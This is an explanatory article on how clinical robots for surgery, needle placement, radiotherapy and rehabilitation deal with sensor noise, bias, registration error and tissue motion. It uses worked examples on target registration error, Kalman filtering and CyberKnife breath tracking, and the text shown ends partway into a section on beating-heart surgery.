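# How clinical robots handle uncertainty from sensors, surroundings and people

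## What a clinical robot can be uncertain about

A clinical robot acts on or near patients receiving care. Surgeons use some to operate, while others scan organs, place needles, support a weak leg, bring food to a patient's mouth or carry supplies along a ward. The United States authorised its first robotic medical device in the 1990s, according to *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), a workshop announcement from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the country's medical devices.

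Clinical robots move according to measurements and predictions, such as how deep a vein lies, how far the liver will slide with the next breath, or whether a visitor in the corridor will step aside. Any of these can be wrong, and the robot may then move incorrectly. Errors arise mainly because sensors give inaccurate readings, tissue and surroundings change after the robot has measured them, and patients, staff or passers-by do things that no model predicted.

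### The machines, and how much each does without a person

The best-known clinical robot is the surgical arm. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, writes that a surgeon using the da Vinci systems of the American company Intuitive usually sits at a console, controls the camera and instruments, and remains responsible for the procedure. Software has begun to take over small tasks. Agler (2026), in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, a set of slides from an FDA official, gives the example of Moon Surgical's Maestro, which recognises the surgeon's instruments in the video and moves the camera by itself to keep a chosen instrument in the centre.

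Robots of the same kind can differ in how much they do on their own. In robotic ultrasound, an arm holds the probe against the skin. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that work alongside clinicians, lists a system that scanned the thyroid on its own in human participants, while staff stood by for safety and clinicians interpreted the images. It also lists abdominal scanners that a specialist steers remotely over a 5G link.

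Needle robots also vary in autonomy. In a trial with 12 participants that Wu and colleagues also list, a retinal surgeon made every clinical decision and steered the robot that delivered a drug beneath the retina. Agler's examples of device autonomy include automated vascular access, in which a machine finds a blood vessel and inserts the needle.

An exoskeleton is a wearable frame or suit that adds force to the wearer's movements. Wu and colleagues report a randomised trial of a soft exoskeleton for people relearning to walk after a stroke. The therapist set the training plan and supervised, and the patient walked with the device's help. A feeding robot, typically an arm fixed to a table or wheelchair, picks up food and brings it to the mouth of someone who cannot lift a spoon. A dressing robot pulls a sleeve over a person's arm. With both robots, the person usually chooses when to start,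 and the robot then moves to touch a face or limb that is free to move.

Ait Ameur, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Human-Robot Collaboration in Healthcare*, describe self-driving delivery robots that took over courier work for hospital kitchen staff and had to fit in with routines that kept changing. They contrast these with robots that disinfect rooms with ultraviolet light. Staff clean, clear and seal the room before the robot runs alone for 20 to 25 minutes. This procedure avoids unpredictable people by keeping them out of the room, which is seldom possible when the robot is working on a patient.

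### Levels of autonomy

*Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, 2021) sorts surgical robots by how much they decide. At level 0, which includes most commercial platforms, the robot makes no decisions. At level 1, it gives the surgeon physical or cognitive assistance. A level 2 robot carries out a surgical task by itself. A level 3 robot also plans the task and updates the plan as it goes, and a level 4 robot plans and carries out a sequence of tasks.

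Other authors number the levels differently, so a level means little without its scale. Yang (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels for medical robots in general and put remotely operated arms at level 0, together with prostheses that follow the user's command. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put remotely operated surgery at level 1. They put laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling at level 4, because the machine removes tissue in a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set or approved the plan. On Attanasio and colleagues' definitions, those machines look more like level 2, since a person made the plan. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* recounts that a technical report of the International Electrotechnical Commission describes a system by four functions instead of a single number: generating an option, selecting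 one, executing it and monitoring it. A bone-milling robot scores high on execution but low on choosing what to cut.

As Nordqvist noted in September 2026, surgeons still control operations in hospitals. In November, Medtronic (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared its Hugo system, which surgeons control from a console, for general surgery, including gallbladder removal and hernia repair. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classifies the surgical robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023 on the Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics scale. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, which uses the same scale, puts 86% of FDA-cleared surgical robots at level 1, with the surgeon in complete control, and 6% at level 3. These are shares of device models, so they do not measure how many operations each model performs or how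 often surgeons switch on the autonomous functions.

The exceptions are narrow. Gumbs and colleagues point to bone milling, eye lasers and radiosurgery (focused radiation aimed at a target in the head), all under a clinician's supervision. Uncertainty about the target's shape or position is lower in these settings because bone keeps its shape, the skull holds its contents roughly in place, and the surgeon docks the eye to the laser before it fires. Soft tissue lacks these constraints. Wu and colleagues list a first patient study of automatic robotic repair of the abdominal aorta, the body's main artery, but it covered four people, and a surgeon supervised and set the threshold for taking over.

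Regulators are still deciding what to ask manufacturers for. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) describes a 50-page draft from September 2026 on what manufacturers should submit, including criteria for delay, position control and software. The FDA scheduled its workshop on autonomous and remotely operated devices for 2 and 3 December.

### From sensing to movement: one needle

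Suppose a robot, guided by ultrasound, has to put a biopsy needle into a 10 mm lump in the liver. The robot repeats a loop of sensing, estimating, predicting, acting and monitoring. The figures here are illustrative.

*Sensing.* The probe sends sound into the abdomen and times the echoes, encoders measure the angles of the arm's joints, and a force sensor measures the push on the needle. Each of these measurements can contain errors. For example, scanners calculate depth from echo time using a sound speed of about 1,540 metres per second, but sound travels through fat at roughly 1,450. If the lump lies beneath 30 mm of fat, the scanner will always show it nearly 2 mm too deep.

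Software estimates the positions of the lump and the needle tip from the readings. This requires registration, which aligns the coordinates of the image with those of the patient and the robot, and often a learned model that outlines the lump in the image. A mistake in either causes an error in the estimate.

The needle takes several seconds to arrive, so the robot must *predict* where the lump will be by then and aim there. Changing tissue makes this prediction uncertain, because the liver slides with breathing and the needle pushes tissue ahead of it before cutting through. Human behaviour adds to the uncertainty, because the patient may cough or hold a breath when the skin stings, and an assistant may lean on the probe.

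*Acting.* The robot advances the needle by a few millimetres, and the accumulated errors affect where it ends up inside the patient. If a depth error of 2 mm and a breathing error of 3 mm are in the same direction, a needle aimed at the centre of the lump ends up 5 mm away, at the lump's edge. One risk Agler lists is that a machine carries out an error before the user can interrupt it.

*Monitoring.* During and after each movement, software compares the sensor readings with the predicted ones. A force higher than expected, or a tip that is off its path, shows that something went wrong earlier in the loop, but seldom shows what. The robot can then continue, repeat a measurement, slow down, stop, or pass control to a person, which is known as handover. Wu and colleagues divide the loop a little differently, into sensing, planning, execution, interaction and safe control. They list sensor noise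 and differences between patients among the main barriers to reliable perception.

### Noise and bias

Noise is random error that averages out over repeated measurements. For example, electronic noise in the scanner makes the edge of the lump jitter from one frame to the next. Bias is a constant or slowly changing error that does not average out, such as the 2 mm that the layer of fat adds to the depth.

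A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two are. Write each depth reading as

z = x + b + e

where x is the true depth, b the bias and e the noise, with a standard deviation of σ. The average of n independent readings scatters around x + b with a standard deviation of σ/√n, and its typical (root-mean-square) error is √(b² + σ²/n). Take σ = 1 mm and b = 2 mm. Averaging 25 readings cuts the scatter from 1 mm to 0.2 mm, but the typical error only falls from 2.24 mm to 2.01 mm. A thousand readings would not bring it below 2 mm. The average also looks trustworthy, because the readings agree so well with one another. Only a comparison with something outside the series can expose the bias: a second sensor that works on another principle, or a reference object at a known depth. And averaging takes time, during which the liver moves.

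Bias matters most where a robot enforces a limit. Penza, Koskinopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical awareness and autonomy in robot-assisted surgery*, describe an orthopaedic robot that locates the tool by camera and resists the surgeon's hand when the tool is about to cross a set boundary. They stress that this depends on reliable perception. If the camera estimate were consistently off by 2 mm in one direction, the robot would enforce the boundary in the wrong place, and reducing the noise in the readings would not correct the error.

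### What a model has not learned

Noise and bias describe errors in a measurement, while aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty describe why a prediction is uncertain. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the measurement or the event, and more training data would not remove it. Whether a patient will cough in the next two seconds is largely aleatoric, so a model trained on records of a million biopsies could estimate the probability well but could not predict the cough with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more relevant data could reduce it. For example, a model that outlines lumps in the liver may do badly on scarred livers if it was trained on few images of them. Several hundred more scans of scarred livers would probably help, but even ten thousand more scans of healthy livers might not.

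An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the model's training data. A liver with a lobe surgically removed would be out-of-distribution for a model trained only on whole livers. Penza and colleagues list conditions that can weaken systems developed on controlled datasets: hidden structures, changing light, limited views, deformed tissue, and variation between patients and procedures.

Nordqvist describes the best-known recent demonstration of autonomous surgery, by a Johns Hopkins system called SRT-H that learned from videos of surgeons. It completed a 17-task gallbladder-removal procedure on all eight gallbladders tried, each outside a living body, even though the researchers varied the starting position and the look of the tissue. The tests involved no bleeding, breathing or complications, so they are weak evidence of how the system would perform when these are present. Even for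 gallbladders outside the body, eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69% (a one-sided 95% bound).

Averaging outlines from several frames does not correct errors that arise because a case is unlike the images a model was trained on. A learned model will usually draw an outline on any image, and 25 frames of the same unfamiliar liver can produce 25 similar but wrong outlines. Some developers train several models for the same task, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

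A robot that is to act on such warnings needs well-calibrated confidence values, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often its predictions are right. (Sensor calibration is a different process, in which a sensor's readings are corrected against a reference.) Suppose that software marks the site of a vein with 90% confidence in 1,000 patients and is right in 900. Its confidence is well calibrated for the group as a whole. But if 50 of those patients have scarred veins and the software is right in only 20 of them, its accuracy for them is 40%. The overall average obscures this because the software is right in 880 of the other 950 patients. A robot that inserts the needle whenever confidence exceeds 85% would go ahead in all 1,000 patients, including the 50 with scarred veins.

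### What the robot can do about it

Each of these conditions needs a different response. The robot can reduce noise by taking more readings, if the target stays still long enough. To deal with bias, it needs an independent check. When the uncertainty is aleatoric, such as whether the patient will cough, the robot can wait for a calm moment, stay farther from the nearest large vessel, or advance in shorter steps. It cannot retrain its model while the needle is in the patient, so in an unfamiliar case it should usually stop and bring in someone who may recognise the situation.

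Wu and colleagues write that a clinical robot must account for sensor noise, variation in its environment and human behaviour to operate safely. Modelling these, they say, lets the robot anticipate failures, adopt conservative strategies or defer to people. A conservative strategy here means giving up speed, reach or autonomy to lower the chance of harm. The claim is plausible, but their narrative review covers it in three sentences and does not test it.

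Wu and colleagues' table of clinical studies summarises findings on image quality, walking ability, procedural success and complications. None of these findings concerns what a robot did when its own estimate was poor. Wu and colleagues ask future studies to report how systems behave when perception is poor, contact force is abnormal, communication is ambiguous or the patient moves unexpectedly.

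## Errors in sensors, calibration and registration

A robot that aims a needle depends on its sensors, their calibration and the registration between scan, patient and robot. Calibration measures quantities that should stay fixed, such as the distance from a tracked marker to the needle tip, or the output of a force sensor that nothing is touching. The *Glossary of Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery and Related Terms* (2025), written for dentists, lists calibration as a term not to be confused with registration. Errors in the two need different repairs, because recalibrating a drill does not help if the patient's jaw has shifted relative to the scan.

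### How each sensor goes wrong

**Optical tracking.** A pair of infrared cameras locates reflective spheres on the instrument and on the patient. The camera in *A Dual-Modal Hybrid Marker for Automatic Registration and Coordinate Hand-Over* (Kim and Kim, 2026) has a stated accuracy of 0.2 mm. *Are fiducial registration error and target registration error correlated?* (Thompson, Dowrick and colleagues, 2021) puts the error towards and away from the cameras at about three times the sideways error. If someone's arm blocks the line of sight, the cameras lose the position, and the software can detect this at once. A loose marker is harder to detect. If someone knocks the reference frame on the patient's bone by 2 mm, the cameras still locate the frame to a fraction of a millimetre, but every position relative to the patient is 2 mm out. If the knock also tilts the frame by 1°, a target 150 mm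 away can shift by a further 2.6 mm.

**Endoscope depth.** A stereo endoscope has two lenses a few millimetres apart. Software finds the same spot of tissue in both images and calculates its depth from the sideways offset between its two positions. An offset error of δ pixels gives a depth error of roughly Z²δ/(fB), where Z is the depth, f the focal length in pixels and B the distance between the lenses. With f = 1,000 and B = 5 mm, a one-pixel error gives a depth error of 0.5 mm at a depth of 50 mm and 2 mm at 100 mm. Smoke from cauterising washes out the texture needed for matching, and pooled blood has little texture. Glare can do more harm because a reflection on wet tissue appears in both images but shifts with the viewpoint, so the software may find a good match and still calculate the wrong depth.

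A force sensor at the tip of an instrument must be tiny and survive sterilisation, so designers often put it outside the body, where it also measures the body wall pushing on the shaft. If the tip presses on the liver with 1 N and the wall pushes with 2 N, the reading can be anything from 1 to 3 N, depending on the directions. Other robots estimate force from motor current, but some of that current goes into overcoming cable friction, which changes sign whenever the motion reverses. Force sensors also drift as they warm up, so a zero reading may no longer mean there is no contact.

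**Joint encoders.** In a cable-driven arm, the motors sit at the base and the encoders usually measure how far the motors have turned. The cable between the motor and the joint stretches and rubs, causing an error that depends on the load and the direction of the last movement. The same encoder reading can therefore correspond to two different tip positions. Half a degree of unmeasured rotation at the base of a 200 mm instrument moves its tip by about 1.7 mm.

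**Ultrasound.** If the scanner is set to the wrong speed of sound, structures appear at the wrong depth, as in the liver example. The image shows a slice of tissue a few millimetres thick, so a needle that crosses it at an angle appears as a bright dot where the shaft passes through. Software that labels this dot as the tip places the tip too shallow. Ribs and poor skin contact also cast shadows that hide anything behind them.

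Delay causes position errors even when a sensor is perfectly accurate, because each reading describes an earlier moment. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured delay of about 156 milliseconds between a movement of the operator's hand and the matching movement of the robot. At a hand speed of 20 mm per second, the instrument trails by about 3 mm. This position error behaves like a bias while the hand moves steadily, but it reverses direction when the hand does.

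### Registration, step by step

Kim and Kim used a navigation system and a plastic model of the lower spine. Their setup had no robot, but a robot guided by a scan needs the same steps.

1. A clinician places a frame near the target. Theirs carries four spheres that the tracking camera can locate and eight small metal markers that show up on a CT scan. A second frame, fixed to the bone, stays in place afterwards.
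2. The scanner takes a CT image with the frame in position.
3. Software, or a person with a mouse, finds the centre of each metal marker in the image.
4. The camera measures the frame. Since the designers know where each metal marker sits on it, this gives the marker positions in the room.
5. Software pairs each marker in the image with its counterpart in the room and calculates the rotation R and shift t that bring the pairs closest together. It minimises the sum of ‖xᵢ − (Rfᵢ + t)‖², where xᵢ is a marker's position in the image and fᵢ its position in the room.
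6. Software transfers the result to the frame on the bone, and the clinician lifts the first frame away.

*Orientation Uncertainty Characteristics of Some Pose Measuring Systems* describes the calculation in step 5, which subtracts the average position from each set of points, forms a 3×3 covariance matrix from the paired points, and factorises that matrix to obtain the rotation. The shift then follows from the two averages.

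### Error at the target

Engineers use three measures of error here. Fiducial localisation error (FLE) is the error in locating a single marker, or fiducial. Fiducial registration error (FRE) is the distance that remains between paired markers after the fit. Target registration error (TRE) is the distance between where the registration puts a target and where the target really is, and it is the one that matters to the patient. In 1998, Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer derived an approximation for it, which MPHY0026's *Registration Metrics*, a teaching page from University College London, gives as

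TRE² ≈ (FLE²/N) × (1 + ⅓ Σ dₖ²/fₖ²)

All the errors are root-mean-square (RMS) values over many repetitions. N is the number of markers. The sum runs over the three principal axes of the marker arrangement (k = 1, 2, 3), which are perpendicular lines through its centre. dₖ is the distance of the target from axis k, and fₖ is the RMS distance of the markers from that axis. The formula assumes that the anatomy is rigid and that the localisation errors are random, independent and equally large in all directions.

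Take a robot that guides a needle into the brain. Four markers sit on the skull at the corners of a flat square with 60 mm sides, and the FLE is 1 mm. The target lies 90 mm straight below the centre of the square. Two of the principal axes run across the square, parallel to its sides. Each marker is 30 mm from each of them, so f₁ = f₂ = 30 mm, and the target is 90 mm from both. The third axis runs straight down through the target, so d₃ = 0. The sum is therefore 9 + 9 + 0 = 18, and

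TRE² ≈ (1/4) × (1 + 18/3) = 1.75 mm²

which makes the TRE about 1.3 mm. At the centre of the square it would be only 0.5 mm, and at a depth of 150 mm it would be 2.1 mm. Small rotation errors cause the growth, because they swing a distant target further than a near one. Spreading the markers wider or placing them around the target reduces the error without any improvement in the camera.

Kim and Kim cite a meta-analysis of optical navigation in the head and spine that found a target registration error of 2.34 mm. They also cite a comparison in 39 spinal patients, in which the error was 1.20 mm with automatic registration from a scan taken during surgery and 1.94 mm with registration by matching the surface of the anatomy.

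### Why a close fit at the markers proves little

Nobody knows the target registration error (TRE) during an operation, because nobody knows the target's true position. But the system can calculate the fiducial registration error (FRE), and often displays it. The 2023 review *Image-to-Patient Registration in Computer-Assisted Surgery of Head and Neck* calls the FRE the only accuracy indicator that a team can measure during registration, but warns that it may mislead surgeons.

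In the brain example, the average FRE would be about 0.7 mm, because FRE² ≈ (1 − 2/N) × FLE². This formula does not include the target's depth, so the screen would show about the same FRE for a target at 10 mm as for one at 150 mm. Adding markers raises the expected FRE but lowers the TRE. With 16 markers spread over the same area, the expected FRE would rise from 0.71 to 0.94 mm, while the TRE at 90 mm would fall from 1.3 to 0.7 mm.

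Fitzpatrick (2009), in *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated*, proved that an unusually low FRE does not mean an unusually good registration for a given patient. The proof holds to a first approximation and for normally distributed localisation errors, and simulation confirmed the result. The registration calculation shifts and rotates the whole set of markers to make the leftover distances small. It therefore absorbs any part of the localisation error that resembles a shift or a rotation, and that is the part that moves the target. The distances left at the markers reflect only the error that the fit could not absorb. Fitzpatrick advises surgeons to stop using goodness of fit to judge registration quality for individual patients.

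The result depends on the errors being ordinary random ones. If one marker has slipped by 10 mm, the pairs will fit badly and the FRE will jump, so a high FRE is still a good reason to stop and check. A low FRE doesn't show that the registration is accurate. Thompson and colleagues note that markers in a straight line can fit closely and still produce extreme errors at the target, because nothing fixes the rotation about the line (one f in the formula becomes zero). When they gave every marker in a simulation the same offset, the average TRE rose and the FRE stayed about the same.

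Kim and Kim found something similar with real people. They used five markers for the fit and held out three as targets. Ten operators picked the marker centres by hand, five times on each of three scans, and software picked them once per scan.

| Method | Mean FRE | Mean TRE | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.149 mm | 0.538 mm | 2.8 s |
| By hand | 0.679 mm | 1.565 mm | 22.6 s |

With both the manual and the software method, the error at the targets was more than twice the error at the markers. Many operators clicked near the visible upper surface of a marker instead of its centre. Repeated manual picks scattered by about 1.1 mm around their average but lay 1.7 to 1.8 mm from the centres that the software found, which implies an average offset of roughly 1.3 to 1.5 mm. An offset shared by all the markers shifts the registration by the same amount, and this one is nearly as large as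 the manual target registration error. The comparison somewhat favours the software, because the same detector also located the three targets, so any constant offset in its detections would cancel out. The targets were also on the frame, not in the spine.

In an overview of surgical guidance, Fitzpatrick shows that methods without markers, such as head frames and surface matching, also depend on pairing points in the image with points in the room and have similar patterns of error.

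### The Kalman filter, and what it does with a bias

After registration, the robot receives new readings many times a second. A Kalman filter is a standard way to combine them. It predicts the next position from the previous estimate, then corrects the prediction with the new reading, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller variance. In one dimension, with a prediction p of variance P and a reading z of variance M:

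K = P/(P + M)

new estimate = p + K(z − p)

new variance = (1 − K)P

Suppose the filter predicts that a vessel wall is 40.0 mm deep, with a variance of 1.0 mm², and a sensor with a variance of 0.25 mm² reads 41.0 mm. The gain, K, is 1.0/(1.0 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 40.8 mm. The new variance is 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2 mm², which gives a standard deviation of 0.45 mm. This is lower than the standard deviations of the prediction (1 mm) and the sensor (0.5 mm), as expected if both contain only random error.

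Suppose the true depth is 40.0 mm and every reading is 1 mm too deep. The first reading pulls the estimate to 40.8 mm on average. If the wall stays still, ten readings bring it to 40.98 mm, while the calculated standard deviation falls to 0.16 mm. The true depth is now about six standard deviations from the estimate, which makes it practically impossible by the filter's own figures. The formula for the new variance contains P and K but not the reading z, so the calculated uncertainty falls with each reading, whatever its value.

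Designers can treat the bias as another unknown and have the filter estimate it. With one sensor and no other information, though, a wall at 41 mm and a wall at 40 mm measured with a 1 mm bias produce the same readings. The filter, like plain averaging, therefore cannot remove the bias without an independent check.

### Combining sensors and catching a failed one

When two sensors measure the same quantity with independent errors, their readings can be averaged with weights inversely proportional to their variances. If a camera locates the tool tip with a variance of 0.25 mm² and the joint encoders with a variance of 1.0 mm², the weights that minimize the combined variance are 0.8 and 0.2, which give 0.2 mm². With these weights, a 1 mm bias in the camera shifts the combined estimate by 0.8 mm.

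*A Fully Sensorized Cooperative Robotic System for Surgical Interventions* (Tovar-Arriaga, Vargas and colleagues, 2012) describes a robot arm that points a needle holder at a target so that a clinician can push the needle in. Such arms return to the same place very reliably, but small errors in the model of their geometry make their absolute position less accurate. On fixed test points, the arm was off by 1.2 mm. The system uses a tracking camera to correct the arm's position, rather than averaging the measurements from the two. When the camera measured the holder and the arm kept correcting itself, the error fell to 0.35 mm, the accuracy of the camera. This removes the arm's own errors but makes the robot dependent on the camera.

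Comparing two sensors is often more useful than blending their readings. In the example above, the difference between the camera and the encoders should scatter around zero with a standard deviation of √1.25, or 1.1 mm. If the software raises an alarm at three standard deviations, a sudden 5 mm jump will trigger it, but a steady 1 mm bias will usually go undetected. Slow drift therefore takes longer to detect than a knock, because the software has to average many readings. If the errors are independent from one reading to the next, averaging 25 differences cuts the standard deviation to 0.22 mm, which is small enough to reveal the 1 mm bias clearly.

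When two sensors disagree, a third sensor can show which one is wrong, or the surgeon can check by touching the tool to a reference point at a known position. Simpler software checks can catch more obvious failures, such as a missing signal, a force reading outside the sensor's range, or a tip that appears to have moved 30 mm in a fiftieth of a second. Software can also flag a reading that has not changed at all, because a working sensor nearly always shows some noise.

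Random noise exceeds a threshold of three standard deviations in about 0.27% of readings. At 50 readings per second, the frame rate of Kim and Kim's camera, that means a false alarm every seven or eight seconds. If the software waits for three such readings in a row, false alarms drop to about one in twelve days of continuous running, but the alarm comes 40 milliseconds after the first bad reading. Errors in real systems tend to come in runs, so false alarms would be more frequent in practice.

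Comparing two sensors will not expose a bad registration if both rely on it. Camera and encoder readings of the tip's position in the room can match to within a tenth of a millimetre while the map from the room to the scan is 3 mm out. *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* (Cho, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that current robots typically carry out a plan without independently checking the registration. It describes one automatic check, for matching X-rays to a CT scan, that failed in more than 6% of cases even in the application it was built for. In the group's own experiments with spine images, users distinguished larger from smaller errors better than chance, but not well enough to be relied on.

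### Adding up the errors

An error budget lists each source of error and shows which ones contribute most. This one continues the brain example. The registration error comes from the calculation above, and the tracking error is that of Tovar-Arriaga and colleagues' camera. The other two figures are assumptions.

| Source | RMS error | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Registration, at the target | 1.32 mm | 1.75 mm² |
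| Needle bending | 0.80 mm | 0.64 mm² |
| Calibration of the needle tip | 0.50 mm | 0.25 mm² |
| Tracking of the needle holder | 0.35 mm | 0.12 mm² |
| Total | 1.66 mm | 2.76 mm² |

The squares of independent errors add, so the total is 1.66 mm rather than the 2.97 mm given by simple addition. Squaring also makes the largest error dominate the total. A perfect tracking camera would reduce the total by only 0.04 mm, whereas halving the registration error would reduce it to 1.2 mm. Biases in the same direction, like the two errors in the liver example, add in full and affect every needle placed until someone corrects them. The budget leaves out any movement of the brain after registration, and the size of the safety margin is a separate decision.

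Clinical studies seldom break down error by source. Alghamdi, Alqahtani and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Assisted Dentistry*, say that the accuracy of implant robots depends on a chain of steps, including imaging, planning, registration and tracking, and that small early errors can carry through even when the robot moves precisely. *Clinical Accuracy and Patient Experience Following Robotic-Assisted Full-Arch Implant Rehabilitation* (2026) reports average deviations from plan of 0.45 mm at the top of the implant, 0.47 mm at the tip and 1.30° in angle. It compares these with deviations of about 1.1 mm in a series of 273 implants placed with another robot, and suggests that rigid fixation, registration from two scans and optical tracking may explain the improvement. That is possible, but the figures are totals for the whole procedure and do not separate registration error from drilling error.

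Recording the drill's final position with the tracking system would help to separate these errors. The gap between that position and the plan would be the execution error, and the gap between it and the scan taken afterwards would come mostly from registration, calibration and tracking. Tovar-Arriaga and colleagues partly separate the errors by reporting 0.81 mm for the calibration between robot and camera and 1.2 mm at the test points, though for a needle robot in a laboratory, not for implants or bone.

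### Recalibrating during an operation

Liang and colleagues' humanoid robot ran into several of these errors at once when a surgeon steered it from a console to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs. Keyhole instruments pass through a port in the abdominal wall and have to pivot there without dragging on it. Purpose-built surgical robots typically enforce the pivot mechanically. The humanoid, a Unitree G1 holding instruments made for human hands, had to keep to a pivot point that its software had estimated. The software based this estimate on printed markers that a camera in the robot's head located before the operation.

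In bench tests, the instrument tip deviated from a straight line by 1.30 mm, and when it traced a circle 80 mm across, the radius was off by 10.40 mm. The researchers attribute the errors mainly to measuring the instruments' dimensions by hand, because the manufacturer does not publish them, and to small errors in locating the markers, which the instrument's length magnified at the tip. The 1.30 mm figure measures scatter around a line fitted to the robot's own path, so it excludes any error in where the line was drawn.

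In the pigs, the port's position shifted because the animals breathed and the robot's base slowly drifted. Software smoothed the estimated port position over time to prevent sudden movements. When the drift grew large, the view deteriorated or an instrument behaved unexpectedly, the team paused, held the instruments still, recalibrated and checked the system before continuing. Liang and colleagues count eight episodes of recalibration or repositioning in the first operation and four in the second, but do not say how many resulted from drift. The team completed both operations without converting to ordinary keyhole or open surgery, though the second involved minor bile leakage and bleeding from the liver. The staff who took part called the interruptions a major limitation that developers would have to resolve before any use in people.

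The surgeon completed two operations despite an error of 10 mm on a circle, most likely because the surgeon watched the tip through the endoscope and corrected it continuously. A robot following a planned path on its own would have needed another way to detect the error. The decision to recalibrate also depended partly on the surgeon's judgement, and the paper gives no figure for how much drift was too much.

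## Moving tissue, varied anatomy and changing surroundings

Even a perfect registration describes the patient at only one moment, and the robot has to act later. Breathing and heartbeat repeat, so software can learn their cycles and predict the motion. When an instrument pulls or cuts tissue, the tissue changes shape in a way that depends on the force, so predicting the change requires a model of how tissue responds. Anatomy differs from one patient to the next, and only examples from many patients can prepare a robot for that. The surroundings also change, as when someone swaps the endoscope or parks a bed in the corridor. These changes follow no cycle and can't be predicted from mechanics, so the robot has to detect them as they happen.

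### Aiming at a tumour that moves with the breath

Accuray's CyberKnife is a robot arm that carries a radiation source and keeps the beam on a tumour while the patient breathes. Continuous X-ray imaging would expose the patient to too much radiation, so the robot's Synchrony software estimates the tumour's position from the movement of the chest. *Real-time intrafraction motion monitoring in external beam radiotherapy* and *Respiratory motion prediction based on deep artificial neural networks in CyberKnife system* describe this method.

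1. A clinician implants small metal markers in or near the tumour, and the patient puts on a vest fitted with lights.
2. Three cameras on the ceiling record the position of the lights 20 to 40 times a second.
3. Before treatment, the machine takes at least eight pairs of X-rays at different points in the breath, including the end of inhalation and the end of exhalation. Each pair gives the position of the metal markers in three dimensions.
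4. Software fits a correlation model, which converts the position of the vest into a position for the tumour.
5. A second model predicts where the tumour will be about 115 milliseconds later, because the system needs that long to process the data and move the arm.
6. The arm re-aims the beam. New X-rays, as often as every 30 seconds, check the estimate during treatment, and software uses them to update the correlation model.

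The simplest correlation model is a straight line, y = a + bs, where s is the height of the vest and y is the position of the tumour. If the chest rises 10 mm while the tumour moves 15 mm, b is 1.5. Many tumours follow a slightly different path when the patient breathes in than when the patient breathes out, so one vest height can correspond to two tumour positions, and the straight line gives a position between them.

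The delay matters most midway through breathing in or out, when the tumour moves fastest. A tumour that moves 15 mm and back every 4 seconds, in a smooth wave, reaches a speed of about 12 mm per second. At that speed, a delay of 115 milliseconds would leave a beam without prediction 1.4 mm behind. *An adaptive fuzzy prediction model for real time tumor tracking in radiotherapy*, from 2013, gives delays of up to 192.5 milliseconds, which would increase the gap to 2.3 mm.

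A robot can also act only during a chosen phase of the breath, which engineers call gating. The end of exhalation is a good choice because the tissue is nearly still. In the same smooth wave, the tumour stays within 1 mm of that end point for about a sixth of each breath, or 0.67 seconds. Real patients tend to rest there for longer. Gating needs less prediction than tracking but takes more time, and a needle movement that takes 2 seconds will not fit into a 0.67-second window.

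### What a cough does to the prediction

Take a simple predictor that assumes the tumour will keep its latest speed for the next 115 milliseconds. The tumour is at rest when the patient coughs, and the cough shifts it by 10 mm in a tenth of a second. (The figures are illustrative, and the vest is assumed to show the tumour's position perfectly.)

| Time since the cough began | Tumour | Beam aimed at | Error |
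|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 10 mm | 0 mm | 10 mm |
| 0.12 s | 10 mm | 12 mm | 2 mm |
| 0.21 s | 10 mm | 21 mm | 11 mm |
| 0.22 s | 10 mm | 10 mm | 0 mm |

The beam first misses the movement entirely because the last prediction was made while the tumour was at rest. A tenth of a second after the tumour stops, the beam overshoots by 11 mm because the predictor has extrapolated from the tumour's earlier speed of 100 mm per second. A predictor that extrapolated less would reduce the overshoot but lag further behind the tumour during ordinary breathing. Real robot arms cannot move this abruptly, so they would overshoot less but take longer to recover.

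A sigh causes a different error, because it can move the vest further than it moved during the X-rays before treatment. If the vest rises 14 mm but those X-rays covered only 10 mm, the straight line puts the tumour at 21 mm. If the tumour has in fact moved 17 mm, the beam is 4 mm off, even with perfect timing. That is more than the 3 mm margin around the tumour in *Comparing dosimetric performance of robust and planning target volume‐based optimization in photon lung stereotactic radiotherapy*. According to the same paper, if an X-ray shows the tumour too far from its predicted position, the beam stops and the system builds a new correlation model. This check will miss a cough that begins and ends between two X-rays.

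Breathing also changes gradually as a patient relaxes or tires. *Evaluation of tracking accuracy of the CyberKnife system using a webcam* cites work by Malinowski and colleagues in which a model without updates lasted 1.1 minutes on average before its error triggered an alarm. Updating the model during treatment stopped the error from growing. More frequent X-rays therefore improve accuracy but increase the radiation dose.

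Published figures for the correlation error vary. According to the review of motion monitoring, Hoogeman and colleagues analysed the log files of 44 lung patients and found an average spread of less than 1 mm in each direction. The 2013 paper cites standard deviations of 1.9 mm along the body, 1.9 mm sideways and 2.5 mm from front to back. Both sets of figures summarise whole treatments, so a few seconds of coughing would hardly affect them.

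### The surface of a beating heart

Some surgeons operate on the heart's arteries while the heart is beating, and a robot that assists them has to move with the heart's surface. The arteries are 0.5 to 2 mm wide. *Reliable Estimation of Heart Surface Motion under Stochastic and Unknown but Bounded Systematic Uncertainties* (Bogatyrenko, Noack and Hanebeck) gives the required accuracy as about 0.1 mm, but the tracking methods it reviews achieved 1 to 1.5 mm.

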